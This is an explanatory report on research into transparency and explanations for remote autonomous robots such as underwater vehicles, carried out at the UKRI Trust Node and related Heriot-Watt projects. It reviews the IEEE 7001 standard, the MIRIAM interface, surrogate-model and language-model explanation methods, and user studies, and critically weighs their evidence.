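# Explainability and transparency research at the UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Trust

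## What was the Trust Node, and what did it mean by transparency?

The UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Trust (the Node) was a British research project on how people come to trust robots and other autonomous systems, how they lose that trust, and how a system might regain it. An autonomous system here means any machine or program that makes decisions for itself under varying amounts of human control, such as a driverless car, a robot submarine, or software that recommends loans. Helen Hastie, a computer scientist at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, led the project from its start in November 2020, with partners at Imperial College London and the University of Manchester. Part of the work examined what a robot should tell people about its behaviour and what effect those explanations have.

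UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, funded the Trust Node through its Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme. UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* gives the programme's total funding as £33 million and names six projects, called nodes. They covered trust, functionality, governance and regulation, resilience, verifiability and security, and each was led by a different university. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which is part of UKRI, ran the programme.

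Sources differ on how much the Node received. Heriot-Watt University's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* page gives a total award of £3.8 million, while National Technology News' *Universities get £3m to bring trust to autonomous systems* gives £3 million. The University of Bristol's *Multidisciplinary Bristol team receives £3m to investigate trustworthiness of future robots* also gives £3 million for Bristol's own node. Both figures for the Trust Node may be right, because British research councils normally pay 80% of the full cost of a university project and leave the university to find the rest, and 80% of £3.8 million is £3.04 million. This explanation is a guess, as none of these pages offers it.

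The other senior academics were Yiannis Demiris at Imperial, Angelo Cangelosi at Manchester and Thusha Rajendran, a psychologist at Heriot-Watt. The University of Manchester's *EN-TRUST* record dates Manchester's share of the work from 1 November 2020 to 30 April 2024. EN-TRUST stands for "Enhanced Transparent Interaction for Trustworthy and Safe Autonomy", so transparency was in the project's name from the beginning. The University of Edinburgh's *Professor Helen Hastie appointed the new Head of School of Informatics* (2023) gives 7 August 2023 as Hastie's first day in that post, almost nine months before the project closed.

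Hastie set out the research plan under three "pillars of trust" in a talk for the University of Edinburgh's *Governance Node Seminar*. The first was computational models of human trust, which are programs that represent how far a person trusts a system. These were to include Theory of Mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others. On the Living With AI Podcast, Rajendran described Theory of Mind as how we understand other people's mental states from their behaviour, and said he and his Node colleagues looked at trust in those terms. The second pillar was adaptation, meaning that the models had to change when a robot made errors or left the controlled conditions of a laboratory. The third was evaluation with users, across many sectors and in realistic scenarios.

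Explanation is one way for a robot to use the first two pillars, rather than a pillar of its own. A model of the user's beliefs is useful largely because it lets the robot choose what to tell her, and after an error, an explanation is one obvious way to try to repair trust. The third pillar tests whether any of this works with real people. Hastie linked transparency to trust most directly at the launch, saying in the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics' *ECR Staff to lead Research Nodes* that the project would manage trust through "transparent interaction".

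### A robot submarine starts to climb

An example can show the differences between several terms in this field that sound interchangeable. An operator in a control room ashore is monitoring an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV), a robot submarine that carries out a mission without continuous human control. The AUV is surveying the seabed some miles away when her screen shows it spiralling upwards. The cause may be harmless. For example, an AUV may come up to check where it is, because satellite positioning does not work under water. But the cause may also be a problem, such as a fault that has made the AUV give up the mission, and the two can look alike on the screen.

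Transparency is the degree to which people can find out what a system is doing and why. If the operator can find out that the AUV is climbing because it needs a position fix, the AUV is transparent to her in that respect. One way to provide transparency is an explanation, which is a statement by or about a system that gives a reason for its behaviour, such as "The vehicle is surfacing to fix its position". The falling depth reading also adds to transparency, because the operator can see from it that the vehicle is climbing, but it isn't an explanation because it doesn't include the reason.

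The operator's mental model is her working idea of what the AUV does, how it works and what it can do. If she already knows that it surfaces for a fix, she may need no explanation. Situation awareness is her knowledge of what is happening in this particular mission and what is likely to happen next, and it goes out of date sooner. She could have either without the other. An engineer who designed the vehicle and has just walked into the control room has an excellent mental model but no situation awareness. A novice who has watched the screen for six hours may know the depth to the metre but not what the spiral means.

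Appropriate trust is trust that matches what the system can do. If the AUV's climb is routine and the operator panics and aborts the mission, she has trusted it too little and loses a day's survey. If a fault has caused the climb and she stops watching, she has trusted it too much. An explanation that reassures her equally in both cases raises her trust without making it more appropriate.

All of this is harder with a remote robot, one that its operator cannot see directly. By contrast, *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper Hastie co-wrote on a draft transparency standard, describes an imaginary company designing a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals. The company decides that the robot doesn't need a function for answering questions, because it has only a few behaviours and can signal each of them with lights and sounds. A nurse in the corridor can hear the signal and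 see the bed that the robot is trying to get round. An operator ashore can see neither her AUV nor what is around it. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so a submerged AUV usually communicates by sound, over links that are slow and prone to dropping out. Nearly everything she knows about the vehicle comes from the vehicle itself, so she has to judge its reliability largely from its own reports.

At the launch, Hastie described this difficulty more generally, saying that a person and a system can lack a mutual understanding of the task and the environment. Working with a remote system is an extreme case. Heriot-Watt had studied it before the Node existed, when it worked with the company SeeByte to build MIRIAM, a chat interface for questioning autonomous underwater vehicles.

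The Node's public statements were less careful about whether trust should rise or fall. Heriot-Watt University wrote of making robots more transparent "and thereby" instilling trust in their users. Hastie's launch statement described situations in which people lose trust "unnecessarily", and gave increased adoption as a goal. These phrases imply that people trust robots too little and that transparency will fix this, which may often be true. But transparency about a faulty AUV should lower the operator's trust, and if it does not, either the transparency is inadequate or she has misread the information. More information also does not reliably increase trust, even when trust is deserved. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Kizilcec in which too much information eroded people's trust in an algorithmic interface.

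### The transparency standard

"Transparency" had no settled meaning when the Node began. Winfield and colleagues cite a survey of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI in which 73 called for transparency, more than for any other principle. They complain that the guidelines issued since EPSRC's *Principles of Robotics* each define it vaguely and in their own way. EPSRC had used the word in a different sense, requiring that a robot's "machine nature" be transparent so that vulnerable people would not mistake it for a living companion.

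IEEE, the international engineers' association, authorised project P7001 in December 2016 to write a testable standard for transparency. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, chaired the project. IEEE's board approved the standard on 8 December 2021, and IEEE published it on 4 March 2022 as IEEE 7001-2021, which IEEE (2022) lists as active. Hastie is one of its 21 authors (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, 2022).

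The Node funded a small part of this work. In the funding note to their 2021 paper, Winfield and colleagues list the Node's grant, EP/V026682/1, as support for Hastie's part, alongside several other grants, including one from the Node's sister project on verifiability. The standard had been in development for almost four years when the Node opened, so it is not a product of the Node, but it is evidence of what Hastie and her co-authors meant by transparency.

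The 2021 draft defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to someone with a stake in the system. The information must be honest, relate to the causes of some action or decision, and be in a form that is meaningful to the recipient. Explainability is the part of transparency that is accessible to non-experts. By this definition, a complete dump of the AUV's internal variables would not be transparent to most operators, because they could not read it, and a soothing falsehood would not count as transparency even if they understood it.

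Winfield and colleagues identify five groups of people who need transparency, for different reasons:

- users
- the general public and bystanders
- safety certification agencies
- accident investigators
- lawyers and expert witnesses

Each group has its own scale, from 0 for no transparency to 5 for the most that anyone can achieve. A system can score high on one scale and low on another, and designers are supposed to assess the ethical risks before choosing their targets. The next table gives the scale for users, as Winfield and colleagues abbreviated it for robots, with the AUV as an illustration. They left level 5 undefined in July 2021, so the wording for that level follows Schor and colleagues, who worked from the August 2021 draft.

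| Level | What the user must have | What that could mean for the AUV's operator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A track on a screen |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A page on when and why the vehicle surfaces |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A practice mission in which she can watch it surface |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function, with a spoken or written answer | "Surfacing to fix position" |
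| 4 | A "what would you do if …?" function | An answer to "what would you do if you lost track of your position?" |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | A running commentary, short for a veteran and fuller for a trainee |

Levels 1, 2 and 4 work on the operator's mental model before the mission starts, and level 4 can continue to do so at sea. Level 3 is the one that applies to the spiral as it happens. When the operator asks her question, the software has to identify the action she means, retrieve the reason for it and put that reason into a sentence she can follow. Retrieving the reason is the difficult step. On the separate scale for accident investigators, a log of the reasons behind a robot's high-level decisions does not appear until level 4. Winfield and colleagues point out that such a log needs access to the inside of the control system, which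 a robot's ordinary programming interface does not normally give. An accurate answer to "why did you just do that?" presumably needs the same access. In 2021 they judged levels 3 and 4 for users to be beyond the state of the art in robotics, though methods were emerging.

The users' scale is not cumulative, so a designer can supply the "why" function without the simulator. It is also a little unclear which group an AUV operator belongs to. Winfield and colleagues place operators alongside designers and builders, among the people who apply the standard, but in their hospital example they count the staff who operate the vacuum cleaner as users. The AUV operator fits both groups, as an expert on missions who may know almost nothing about the vehicle's software.

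A system meets each level if the required feature is demonstrably present. This makes the standard usable, because an assessor doesn't have to measure anyone's comprehension, but it is also the standard's main weakness as a guide to trust. A robot complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a manual is enough. At level 3, an AUV whose explanations confuse every operator could pass as easily as one whose explanations are clear, provided that the explanations are honest and the assessor finds them meaningful.

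Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that turning a raw log into an explanation requires interpretation, which may introduce errors or bias. They also cite research in which tools for explaining a model made people over-confident in it. In another of their invented cases, about an internet-connected teddy bear, the hazards include both the child and the parents trusting the toy too much. The remedy at level 1 is a manual that warns the parents of this danger, so the purpose of this form of transparency is partly to reduce trust.

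Designers have had mixed feelings about the scale. Between September and December 2021, Schor and colleagues surveyed and interviewed people who build algorithmic systems. They used the late draft of the standard, which they say did not differ significantly from the published version on the points they studied. Participants thought transparency was important and hard to achieve, and they welcomed help with it, but many did not find the standard's recommendations for users particularly appropriate.

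## How did the underwater and offshore interfaces produce explanations?

By 2018 an operator could type "Why is the vehicle spiralling up?" into MIRIAM and get a reason back. Three years later, Winfield and colleagues judged a robot's "why did you just do that?" function to be beyond the state of the art. Heriot-Watt and SeeByte managed this early because their software looked up the reasons a human expert had given for climbs of that kind. This avoided the hardest step, which was retrieving the AUV's own reason for climbing.

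### The chat window

*MIRIAM* (Hastie, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2017) presented the first version of the interface. The name stands for Multimodal Intelligent inteRactIon for Autonomous systeMs. The left of the screen showed SeeTrack, SeeByte's commercial mission display, with a map of the vehicle's track, and the right showed a chat window. The data came from Neptune, the SeeByte software that controls the vehicles and can change a mission plan when they meet an obstacle or find something of interest.

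The operator could ask MIRIAM what the vehicle was doing, how far a survey had got, when it would finish, or what was wrong with the hardware. MIRIAM also sent unprompted messages about faults, a low battery or a change of objective, and pinned the critical ones so they would not scroll out of sight. But it could not yet explain why the vehicle behaved as it did. Hastie and colleagues left that for a future version.

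Dstl, the UK Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, funded this work, as did a fellowship Hastie held from the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Leverhulme Trust. EPSRC's ORCA Hub, a programme on offshore robots that ran from 2017 to 2021, helped fund the 2018 studies of MIRIAM's explanations and of situation awareness. None of the money came from the Node, which did not yet exist.

### From a question to a sentence

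In *Explain Yourself*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) added answers to "why" and "why not" questions. When the operator asks about the spiral, a parser with hand-written rules identifies what she is asking and which vehicle she means. It takes names such as "auv1" from the mission plan, so nobody has to program them in. It also handles follow-up questions, so after asking for one vehicle's battery level, she can type "What about vehicle1?" and get the right answer.

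The software then uses a decision tree, a branching diagram of the things the AUV may do and the possible reasons for each. It checks the reasons for spiralling up against the mission's current status and history, and assigns a probability to each reason that remains possible. It labels the answer "high confidence" if the probability is above 80%, "medium" from 40% to 80%, and "low" below 40%. The researchers set these thresholds with the expert, but they do not describe how the software calculates the probability.

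An answer can improve simply because more data has arrived from the vehicle. In an example from *Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018), MIRIAM first offers two reasons, each with medium confidence: the vehicle is getting a GPS fix before a survey, or it is moving to its safe depth of 5 metres. After a message reports that the vehicle has reached the survey area, the operator asks again, and MIRIAM names only the GPS fix, with high confidence. *Explainable Autonomy* also compared fuller and terser versions of such answers.

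MIRIAM uses the same tree to answer "why not" questions. If the operator notices that the AUV has gone a long time without a fix, she can ask why, and MIRIAM may reply that the vehicle is not allowed to take one on the way to its next target. She thus learns a rule she can use for the rest of the mission.

The last step is to fill in a template, a ready-made sentence with gaps. The alternative was statistical text generation, in which a program learns phrasing from examples and may word the same fact differently each time. MIRIAM's customers, who included the military and technicians in the energy industry, did not want that variation because they work with a set vocabulary and standard procedures. *Keep Me in the Loop* (Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2018) reports that the funders also wanted regular wording. The confidence labels are blunt because informal feedback from users suggested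 that words such as "likely", which weather forecasters use, might make operators doubt the whole system.

### The expert behind the tree

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues collected the reasons in the tree using a method they call "speak-aloud". An expert watched videos of missions on SeeTrack and explained why the vehicle was doing what it did, and the researchers arranged these reasons into the tree. They claim that the method is "agnostic" to the type of autonomy, so it would suit a vehicle that follows hand-written rules as well as one run by a deep neural network.

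The method can be applied to any vehicle software because it never examines the software, but the accuracy of its explanations depends on how well the expert understands the vehicle. An expert who knows a rule-based program well can probably explain it fairly accurately. With a neural network whose own designers cannot say why it acted, the expert would be guessing. The operator might still see that guess labelled "high confidence", because the label reflects how well a reason fits the mission data and does not account for the expert's understanding. The tree can also omit causes. If the expert never watched a mission in which a leak made the AUV surface, and didn't think of leaks independently, the tree will have no branch for them. Neither of the 2018 papers on the method reports a check of the tree against Neptune's actual decisions.

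Whether MIRIAM's answers count as explanations depends on the definition. At a 2019 seminar, a working group that included Chiyah Garcia defined an explanation as any representation of information that makes its target group understand the thing being explained. The group's account, in the report edited by Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel (2019), *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, allows a human expert to produce the explanation. A plausible but wrong reason would satisfy the operator as well as the right one, so MIRIAM's answers can meet this definition and still fail the test in the draft transparency standard, which requires information to relate to the causes of a decision.

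In *Explain Yourself*, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues see an advantage in drawing the expert from the same pool of people as the operators, since his reasons will fit their assumptions. That should make the answers easy to follow. But if operators generally misunderstand some feature of the vehicle, the expert may share the mistake, and MIRIAM's answers will confirm it.

### Did the chat improve situation awareness?

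Later papers from the group overstate the evidence that chat and display together increased situation awareness compared with the display alone. Of the two papers usually cited for this claim, the 2017 demonstration contains no evaluation, and in *Keep Me in the Loop*, every participant had both the chat and the display.

Robb and colleagues recruited 16 people who had helped develop the original display. Each watched a simulated mission at eight times normal speed. The experimenter paused it at set points to ask one of eight questions, such as whether the battery would last to the recovery point. Situation awareness, measured as the share of correct answers, averaged 85%. Participants also said where they had found each answer, and could name both the chat and SeeTrack. On average, they named the chat for 6.3 of the eight answers and SeeTrack for 3.9.

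The more often participants used the chat, the better they scored. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.72 after the researchers controlled for each person's preference for thinking in diagrams and spatial relations. For SeeTrack use, it was −0.58. These correlations are strong for such a small group, but they don't show that the chat caused the better scores. Sharper participants may have found the chat the quickest way to get an answer. Some of the questions also suited the chat, such as "What is the total mission progress?", which could be typed in almost word for word. Robb and colleagues chose this design because experts are scarce, and they acknowledge that novelty may have played a part. More persuasively, people who had helped to build the display still used the chat more often.

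Even taken at face value, the study supports using chat for status reports, not for explanations. The version tested gave updates and alerts, and one participant complained that it could not explain what a "general electric fault" was. Robb and colleagues added definitions and explanations of behaviour afterwards. Hastie, Liu and Patron (2017) did compare two conditions in *Trust Triggers for Multimodal Command and Control Interfaces*, but these were the combined interface and language alone. They found that users had a clearer mental model with the combined interface, which is evidence for keeping the map.

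### At sea and offshore

In 2018 the group moved MIRIAM from simulation to sea trials. *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications for Improved Command* (Robb, Scharff Willners and colleagues, 2018) describes six days of trials in a Scottish sea loch, spread over about six weeks. A robot boat received the AUV's acoustic messages and relayed them ashore by WiFi, so an operator in a control room could question the vehicle while it surveyed the seabed. The mission plan and objectives came through correctly, but the vehicle's position sometimes did not, because the real AUV formatted its messages differently from the simulated one. MIRIAM's software also assumed that vehicles were always within WiFi range, as they had been in simulation. Such faults can affect explanations as well as status reports, because the tree uses mission data to choose between reasons.

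The ORCA Hub had a different problem, since an emergency on an offshore platform may call for several kinds of robot. In *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots*, Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie (2020) imagine a ground robot that inspects the scene, a heavier one that puts out the fire and a drone that photographs the damage. The operator may see each robot only as a moving dot. They propose MIRIAM as a go-between that tracks what every robot can do and advises the operator which to send. If she tries to send a robot without a camera to inspect an area, MIRIAM can explain why that won't work. Nobody has to interpret the machine's behaviour in this case, because the missing camera is the actual reason for the advice.

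*Exploring Interaction with Remote Autonomous Systems* (2019), one of several smaller studies related to this proposal, reports on twelve marine scientists and engineers who tried a prototype conversational agent, and draws nine design recommendations from their reactions. In *Towards a Conversational Agent for Remote Robot-Human Teaming*, Lopes, Robb and colleagues embodied the agent in a Furhat social robot. The 2020 proposal suggests that a shared gaze or a tone of voice might convey what a robot can do without a list of its functions. It also suggests that an agent with something like Theory of Mind could notice and correct the operator's false beliefs, an idea that reappeared in the Node's first pillar. The paper contains no new experiment to test these plans.

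### Taking the reasons from the software

Konstantinos Gavriilidis, a researcher at Heriot-Watt, worked with Hastie and SeeByte on methods that rely less on the expert. *Plan Verbalisation for Robots Acting in Dynamic Environments* (Gavriilidis, Carreno and colleagues, 2021) describes software that builds explanations from the planner, the program that chooses a sequence of actions to reach the mission's goals. The software turns each action into a sentence and tracks whether the vehicle has completed or cancelled it. When an action fails, the system that detected the failure supplies the type of error, the level of risk and details such as a water leak. An AUV that surfaces because of a leak could therefore report the leak even if no expert had foreseen it. The sentences do not explain why the planner chose one sequence of actions over another, and the method only works on vehicles with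 this kind of planner.

The Node helped to fund the next two papers, alongside an EPSRC partnership with industry and other sources. *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* (Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, 2022) still used a decision tree, but a computer built it from the vehicle's data. The data paired the state of the vehicle and its mission, including its battery, location and objectives, with the behaviour that followed. Each fork in the tree is a condition, each end point is a behaviour, and the conditions on the path to a behaviour explain it. For example, if the path to "obstacle avoidance" passes through "Was an obstacle found?", the explanation is that the vehicle found an obstacle.

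A tree of this kind is a surrogate model, a simpler model fitted to the behaviour of a more complex system. Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023) tested one in *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*. They recorded 5,056 moments from ten simulated missions and described each moment by five features, such as whether the vehicle had found an obstacle. They trained five kinds of model to predict which of six behaviours the vehicle was carrying out. The decision tree was right 89.8% of the time and a small neural network 89.9%, so they chose the tree because people can read it. In a trial with two robot boats on the Charles River in Boston, the tree was right for 99% of 1,331 recorded moments, though the boats did not use the holding-position behaviour in that trial.

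For models too complex to read directly, the researchers tried Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features that went into it:

f(x) = E[f(X)] + φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃ + φ₄ + φ₅

Here f(x) is the model's score for a behaviour at this moment, E[f(X)] is its average score without information about any of the features, and each φ is how much one feature raises or lowers the score. The feature with the largest φ becomes the main reason in the explanation.

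This answers about half of the objection to the speak-aloud method, because anyone can now count how often the surrogate tree is wrong about what the vehicle is doing. But the accuracy figures do not show whether the tree predicts the right behaviour for the right reason. In one of the paper's examples, the tree misidentified the behaviour after a survey had begun and produced a false explanation. The tree had relied on three features for that prediction, while the Shapley values credited only one, the current objective. The two methods gave different reasons for the same prediction, and both examined the tree rather than Neptune itself.

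Gavriilidis and colleagues suspect that some errors arose because they had not recorded a relevant part of the vehicle's internal state. If the true cause is missing from the data, the surrogate can only identify factors that tend to occur with it. The method also still relied on a human expert, as a SeeByte specialist had defined the behaviours in an interview, and these definitions guided the choice of features. The researchers evaluated the explanations with users only informally.

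### Language models

SimpleNLG, a rule-based program for building grammatical sentences, worded the 2023 explanations. *Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation* (Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues, 2024) used language models instead. The Node did not fund this work, which was supported by an EPSRC doctoral training centre, a Scottish engineering partnership and SeeByte. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo write questions and explanations for states recorded in simulated missions, then used the resulting 8,051 examples to train three smaller models. The best, Mistral-7B, scored about 98% on a measure of whether it reported details such as speed and heading correctly.

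That measure does not test whether the stated reason is the actual reason for the vehicle's behaviour. GPT-3.5 produced the reasons in the training examples by interpreting a list of vehicle states, guided by instructions from the researchers. It in effect replaced the speak-aloud expert, but had less information about the vehicle than he did.

Twenty-one people from robotics companies and universities took part in the user studies. They answered 76% of questions about a mission correctly when they had explanations of why the vehicle acted, 70% with answers to "why not" questions and 60% with answers to "what if" questions. Gavriilidis and colleagues compare these figures with the 33% expected from random guessing. This is a weak baseline because participants also watched the mission on video, and the studies had no group that watched it without explanations. When participants chose between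 texts without knowing their origin, they preferred an expert's template in 70% of cases and the language model's version in 15%. Each choice offered two templates and only one model text, but that alone would not produce so wide a gap. The result appears to match the preference customers expressed in 2018.

Much stronger language models are now available, and they may write explanations that operators like better, but they still need to be given the true reason for a robot's decision. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) draws explanations from the behaviour tree, a structure that some robots' controllers step through to choose each action. It describes the robot's situation as a set of variables and its options as a set of actions that includes doing nothing. A counterfactual explanation then identifies a change in the situation that would have led to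 a different decision. For example, an AUV might tell its operator that it would have stayed at depth if its last position fix had been more recent. Because the explanation comes from the tree that controls the robot, it does not depend on an observer's guess. However, the method works only on vehicles with a behaviour tree, whereas the earlier approach was claimed to suit any kind of autonomy.

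## Which explanations help people understand a robot they cannot see?

An operator who asks why her AUV is climbing could get one reason or several, in a few words or at length. Hastie's group tested such choices in two experiments, in 2018 and 2023. In the first, AUV specialists gave the highest ratings to explanations that offered several reasons in few words. In the second, which the Node partly funded, members of the public trusted the robot most after reading the longest explanation. The experiments varied different things, so the results don't necessarily conflict, and both are weaker than they look.

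### Several reasons or one?

In *Explainable Autonomy*, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues varied the soundness and completeness of MIRIAM's answers. They used "soundness" to mean how detailed each reason is and "completeness" to mean how many of the possible reasons the operator gets. The decision tree behind the answers had general reasons near the top and details at the ends of its branches, so an answer low in soundness stopped at the general reason. An answer low in completeness gave only the most likely reason. The researchers left out answers low in both because they thought these would omit too much to be useful.

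The 21 participants worked with AUV software, for example as operators or engineers, and formed three groups of seven. Everyone watched the same three mission videos in the same order, with the chat beside the map. In the videos, an operator asked why the AUV was spiralling down, why it was spiralling up, and why it was not attending to one of its targets. Only the wording of MIRIAM's answers differed between groups.

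| Version | Answer to "Why is the vehicle spiralling up?" | Self-rated understanding (out of 7) | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several detailed reasons | A GPS fix at the start of the survey, for better data; or a move to its safe depth of 5 metres | 5.31 | 76.7% |
| One detailed reason | A GPS fix at the start of the survey, for better data | 5.00 | 68.4% |
| Several brief reasons | A GPS fix; or a move to its safe depth | 5.86 | 72.0% |

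The brief explanations with several reasons came first for understanding. They also came first for satisfaction and for being worth reading, but those differences were not significant, and neither were the differences in trust.

The researchers measured understanding only through participants' own ratings. After each video, participants rated how far the explanations had helped them to understand how AUVs work and what the AUVs were doing, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. They did not ask why the AUV had climbed, so a participant who had the reason wrong could still have given the highest ratings. The same group did ask factual questions in its other 2018 study, on situation awareness. Participants in the video study had also rated their existing understanding of how AUVs work at 6.2 out of 7, which left little for a chat window to add.

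The significance tests also have a problem. Each person rated three videos, and ratings from one person tend to be similar. A sound test allows for this, for instance by averaging each person's ratings first. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues do not describe any such step, and their figures suggest that they treated 63 ratings as if they came from 63 people. They used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the scores and measures how far the groups' ranks differ. They report a statistic of 17.85, but with 21 people in three equal groups and no tied scores, the maximum is 17.82, which requires that the groups' scores do not overlap at all. Ties can raise the maximum somewhat, but 21 scores could hardly have produced that figure when the groups' averages were less than a point apart and individual ratings typically varied by about a point.

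Counting repeated ratings as independent makes chance differences look significant, so the advantage of brief answers is tentative at best. The advantage also changed over time, and the group that got one detailed reason ended with the highest score of the three for understanding how AUVs work. Seven people per group is too few to draw a firm conclusion, but detail may be more helpful over a longer mission.

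The second video provides a better argument for giving several reasons. In it, new data changed the most likely reason between the operator's first question and her second. The group given one reason saw MIRIAM change its answer, while the other groups had already seen the eventual reason on the list. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest that this apparent change of mind may explain that group's lower trust scores. The scores did not differ significantly, so they can't show this, but an operator would have good cause to be unsettled by such a change.

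### What "soundness" used to mean

The terms soundness and completeness come from *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), which defined soundness differently, as the truthfulness of each part of an explanation. Completeness was how much of the system the explanation covered. Seventeen people without a computing background received song recommendations with explanations of how the software, which combined 100 decision trees, had chosen them. The least sound explanation described a much cruder substitute for this software that judged each song by a single feature, such as its loudness.

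Kulesza and colleagues scored each participant by subtracting the number of incorrect statements they made about the software from the number of correct ones. Three of the top four scores came from people who received the most truthful and most complete explanations. The three lowest trust ratings came from people who got the crude substitute, one of whom complained that it kept coming back to loudness.

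Chiyah Garcia and colleagues found that their participants preferred less soundness, and attributed the difference between the two experiments to expertise, since specialists did not need the extra detail. That is plausible, but the experiments also defined soundness differently, which matters too. MIRIAM's brief answers, such as "The vehicle is doing a GPS fix", left out detail but were just as true as the longer versions, so the 2018 experiment does not support simplifying an explanation until it is false. Completeness seemed to help in both experiments.

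### Action, context and history

Both experiments studied working systems. Explanations of failures need different information, which *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) divides into three parts: the action the robot was attempting when it failed, the context that caused the failure, and the history of what the robot had managed just before. "Robot could not find the object" gives only the action. Adding that the object is hidden from view supplies the context, and adding that the robot had finished scanning supplies the history.

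Das and colleagues showed 70 people a simulated robot failing to carry things, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. Each participant diagnosed six failures unaided, then twelve more with one type of explanation or none. Explanations that included context led to better diagnoses than explanations that gave only the robot's action, or no explanation. The researchers did not measure trust, and they were considering a robot in the same room as its user.

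Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023) adapted these categories to a remote robot in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*. They acknowledge the Node's grant and two others, and their industrial partner was the energy company TotalEnergies. They analysed 238 sets of responses from lay people recruited online, who watched videos of a simulated inspection robot moving around a gas station. Two videos showed successful missions to familiarise participants with the task, and five showed failures.

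After each video the participant chose what had happened from a list and rated their confidence in the answer from 0 to 100. They then read the robot's explanation and answered again. The researchers calculated two changes for each person over the five failures:

change in correctness = (correct answers after reading − correct answers before) ÷ 5

change in confidence = average of (confidence after reading − confidence before)

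Someone who recognised two faults from the videos and four after reading would score +0.4 for correctness. A score of zero is ambiguous because it could mean the person was right both before and after reading, or wrong both times.

Each participant saw only one style of explanation. The five styles are given below for a robot that had stopped because its battery was low. Comparisons are with the control group, which learned only the robot's goal.

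| Content | What the robot told participants (last three shortened) | Correctness | Confidence | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only (control) | "My goal was to move from Point A to Point B." | – | – | – |
| Action | "I could not navigate on my planned path to my destination." | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Action and context | I could not get there because I had worked hard earlier and was short of power | Higher | Higher | No significant difference |
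| Action and history | I set off along my path, then slowed to a stop and could not go on | No significant difference | Higher | No significant difference |
| Action, context and history | I set off along my path, then stopped because I had worked hard earlier and was short of power, so I could not go on | Higher | Higher | Higher |

Context clearly improved fault identification, and both styles that included it beat all three that did not. This result is less impressive because the context nearly gave participants the answer. Someone who has just read that the robot was short of power needs little insight to pick the battery from a list of faults. Das and colleagues also asked participants for a remedy, which was a harder test because the explanations did not contain one. Context helped with this too, but only compared with no explanation at all.

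Participants who were given history without context got an explanation that retold what they had just watched but gave no cause. Their confidence rose significantly more than the control group's, while their correctness fell slightly, by an amount that chance could explain. Robb and colleagues call this misplaced confidence and warn that it could have serious consequences outside the laboratory. An AUV operator who reads that her vehicle left the survey area, began to climb and could not continue has learned nothing about the fault, but she may stop looking for it if she thinks she understands it.

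This also casts doubt on the 2018 scores. If people can feel surer after reading an explanation without learning anything from it, their ratings of their own understanding are poor evidence of it.

### Did the longest explanation earn its length?

Robb and colleagues conclude that explanations combining action, history and context perform best. In their abstract, they add that history increases trust and confidence, and helps people keep an accurate mental model, but only when combined with context. Their results do not establish this. They note that history raised confidence even without context. To show that history adds something to context, they would need the full explanation to outperform the one with only action and context, but they report no significant advantage for correctness, confidence or trust.

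People trusted the robot more with the fullest explanation, which included history, than with the control or the bare action. Trust with context but no history fell between the control and the fullest explanation, and did not differ significantly from either. This doesn't show that history increases trust, even though only the explanation with history differed significantly from the control. Two styles can be almost equally good and still produce that result if one falls just short of the threshold. In an experiment by Das and colleagues, people who got history also did better than people who got no explanation, but the researchers report no significant gain over explanations without history. Neither experiment detected a loss from leaving the history out.

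In the low-battery explanation, the robot told participants that it had been "working hard", which is an excuse as well as a cause, so some of the extra trust may have been sympathy. Robb and colleagues could have checked this by comparing that wording with a plain statement that the battery was low.

They also write that an explanation can "help rebuild the trust after an error". Their experiment was not designed to show this. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire only once, after all seven videos. They had answered questions about their attitudes to robots beforehand, but only so that the researchers could check that the groups were alike. To show that trust was rebuilt, the researchers would have needed to measure it at least before a failure, after the failure, and after the explanation. The experiment can support only the claim that one group trusted the robot more than two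 others at the end. That higher trust isn't clearly a good result, because the robot had failed in five of the seven videos.

The experiment is also a limited guide for operators ashore because participants could watch the robot slow down and stop, even though it was remote in the story. Someone supervising an AUV has only a track on a map and whatever messages get through. History repeated what participants had already seen, but it might be new to an operator, especially if she had just come on shift or the link had dropped out. History might therefore be more useful for a robot that nobody can see than it was in this experiment.

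### Why did specialists do best with brief answers?

Prior knowledge is the obvious explanation. An AUV engineer knows that a position fix improves survey data and does not want to be told this every time. A member of the public may not know why an inspection robot would stop. Robb and colleagues suggest that expert operators might find the fullest explanations too verbose.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they largely tested different things. In the 2018 experiment, every version of MIRIAM's answer gave at least one reason for the climb, so every version contained what Das and colleagues call context. That experiment tested how much to add to the reason, while the 2023 experiment largely tested whether to give a reason at all. Lay people were not shown to need more than the action and its cause, so a brief statement of the cause may suit both groups.

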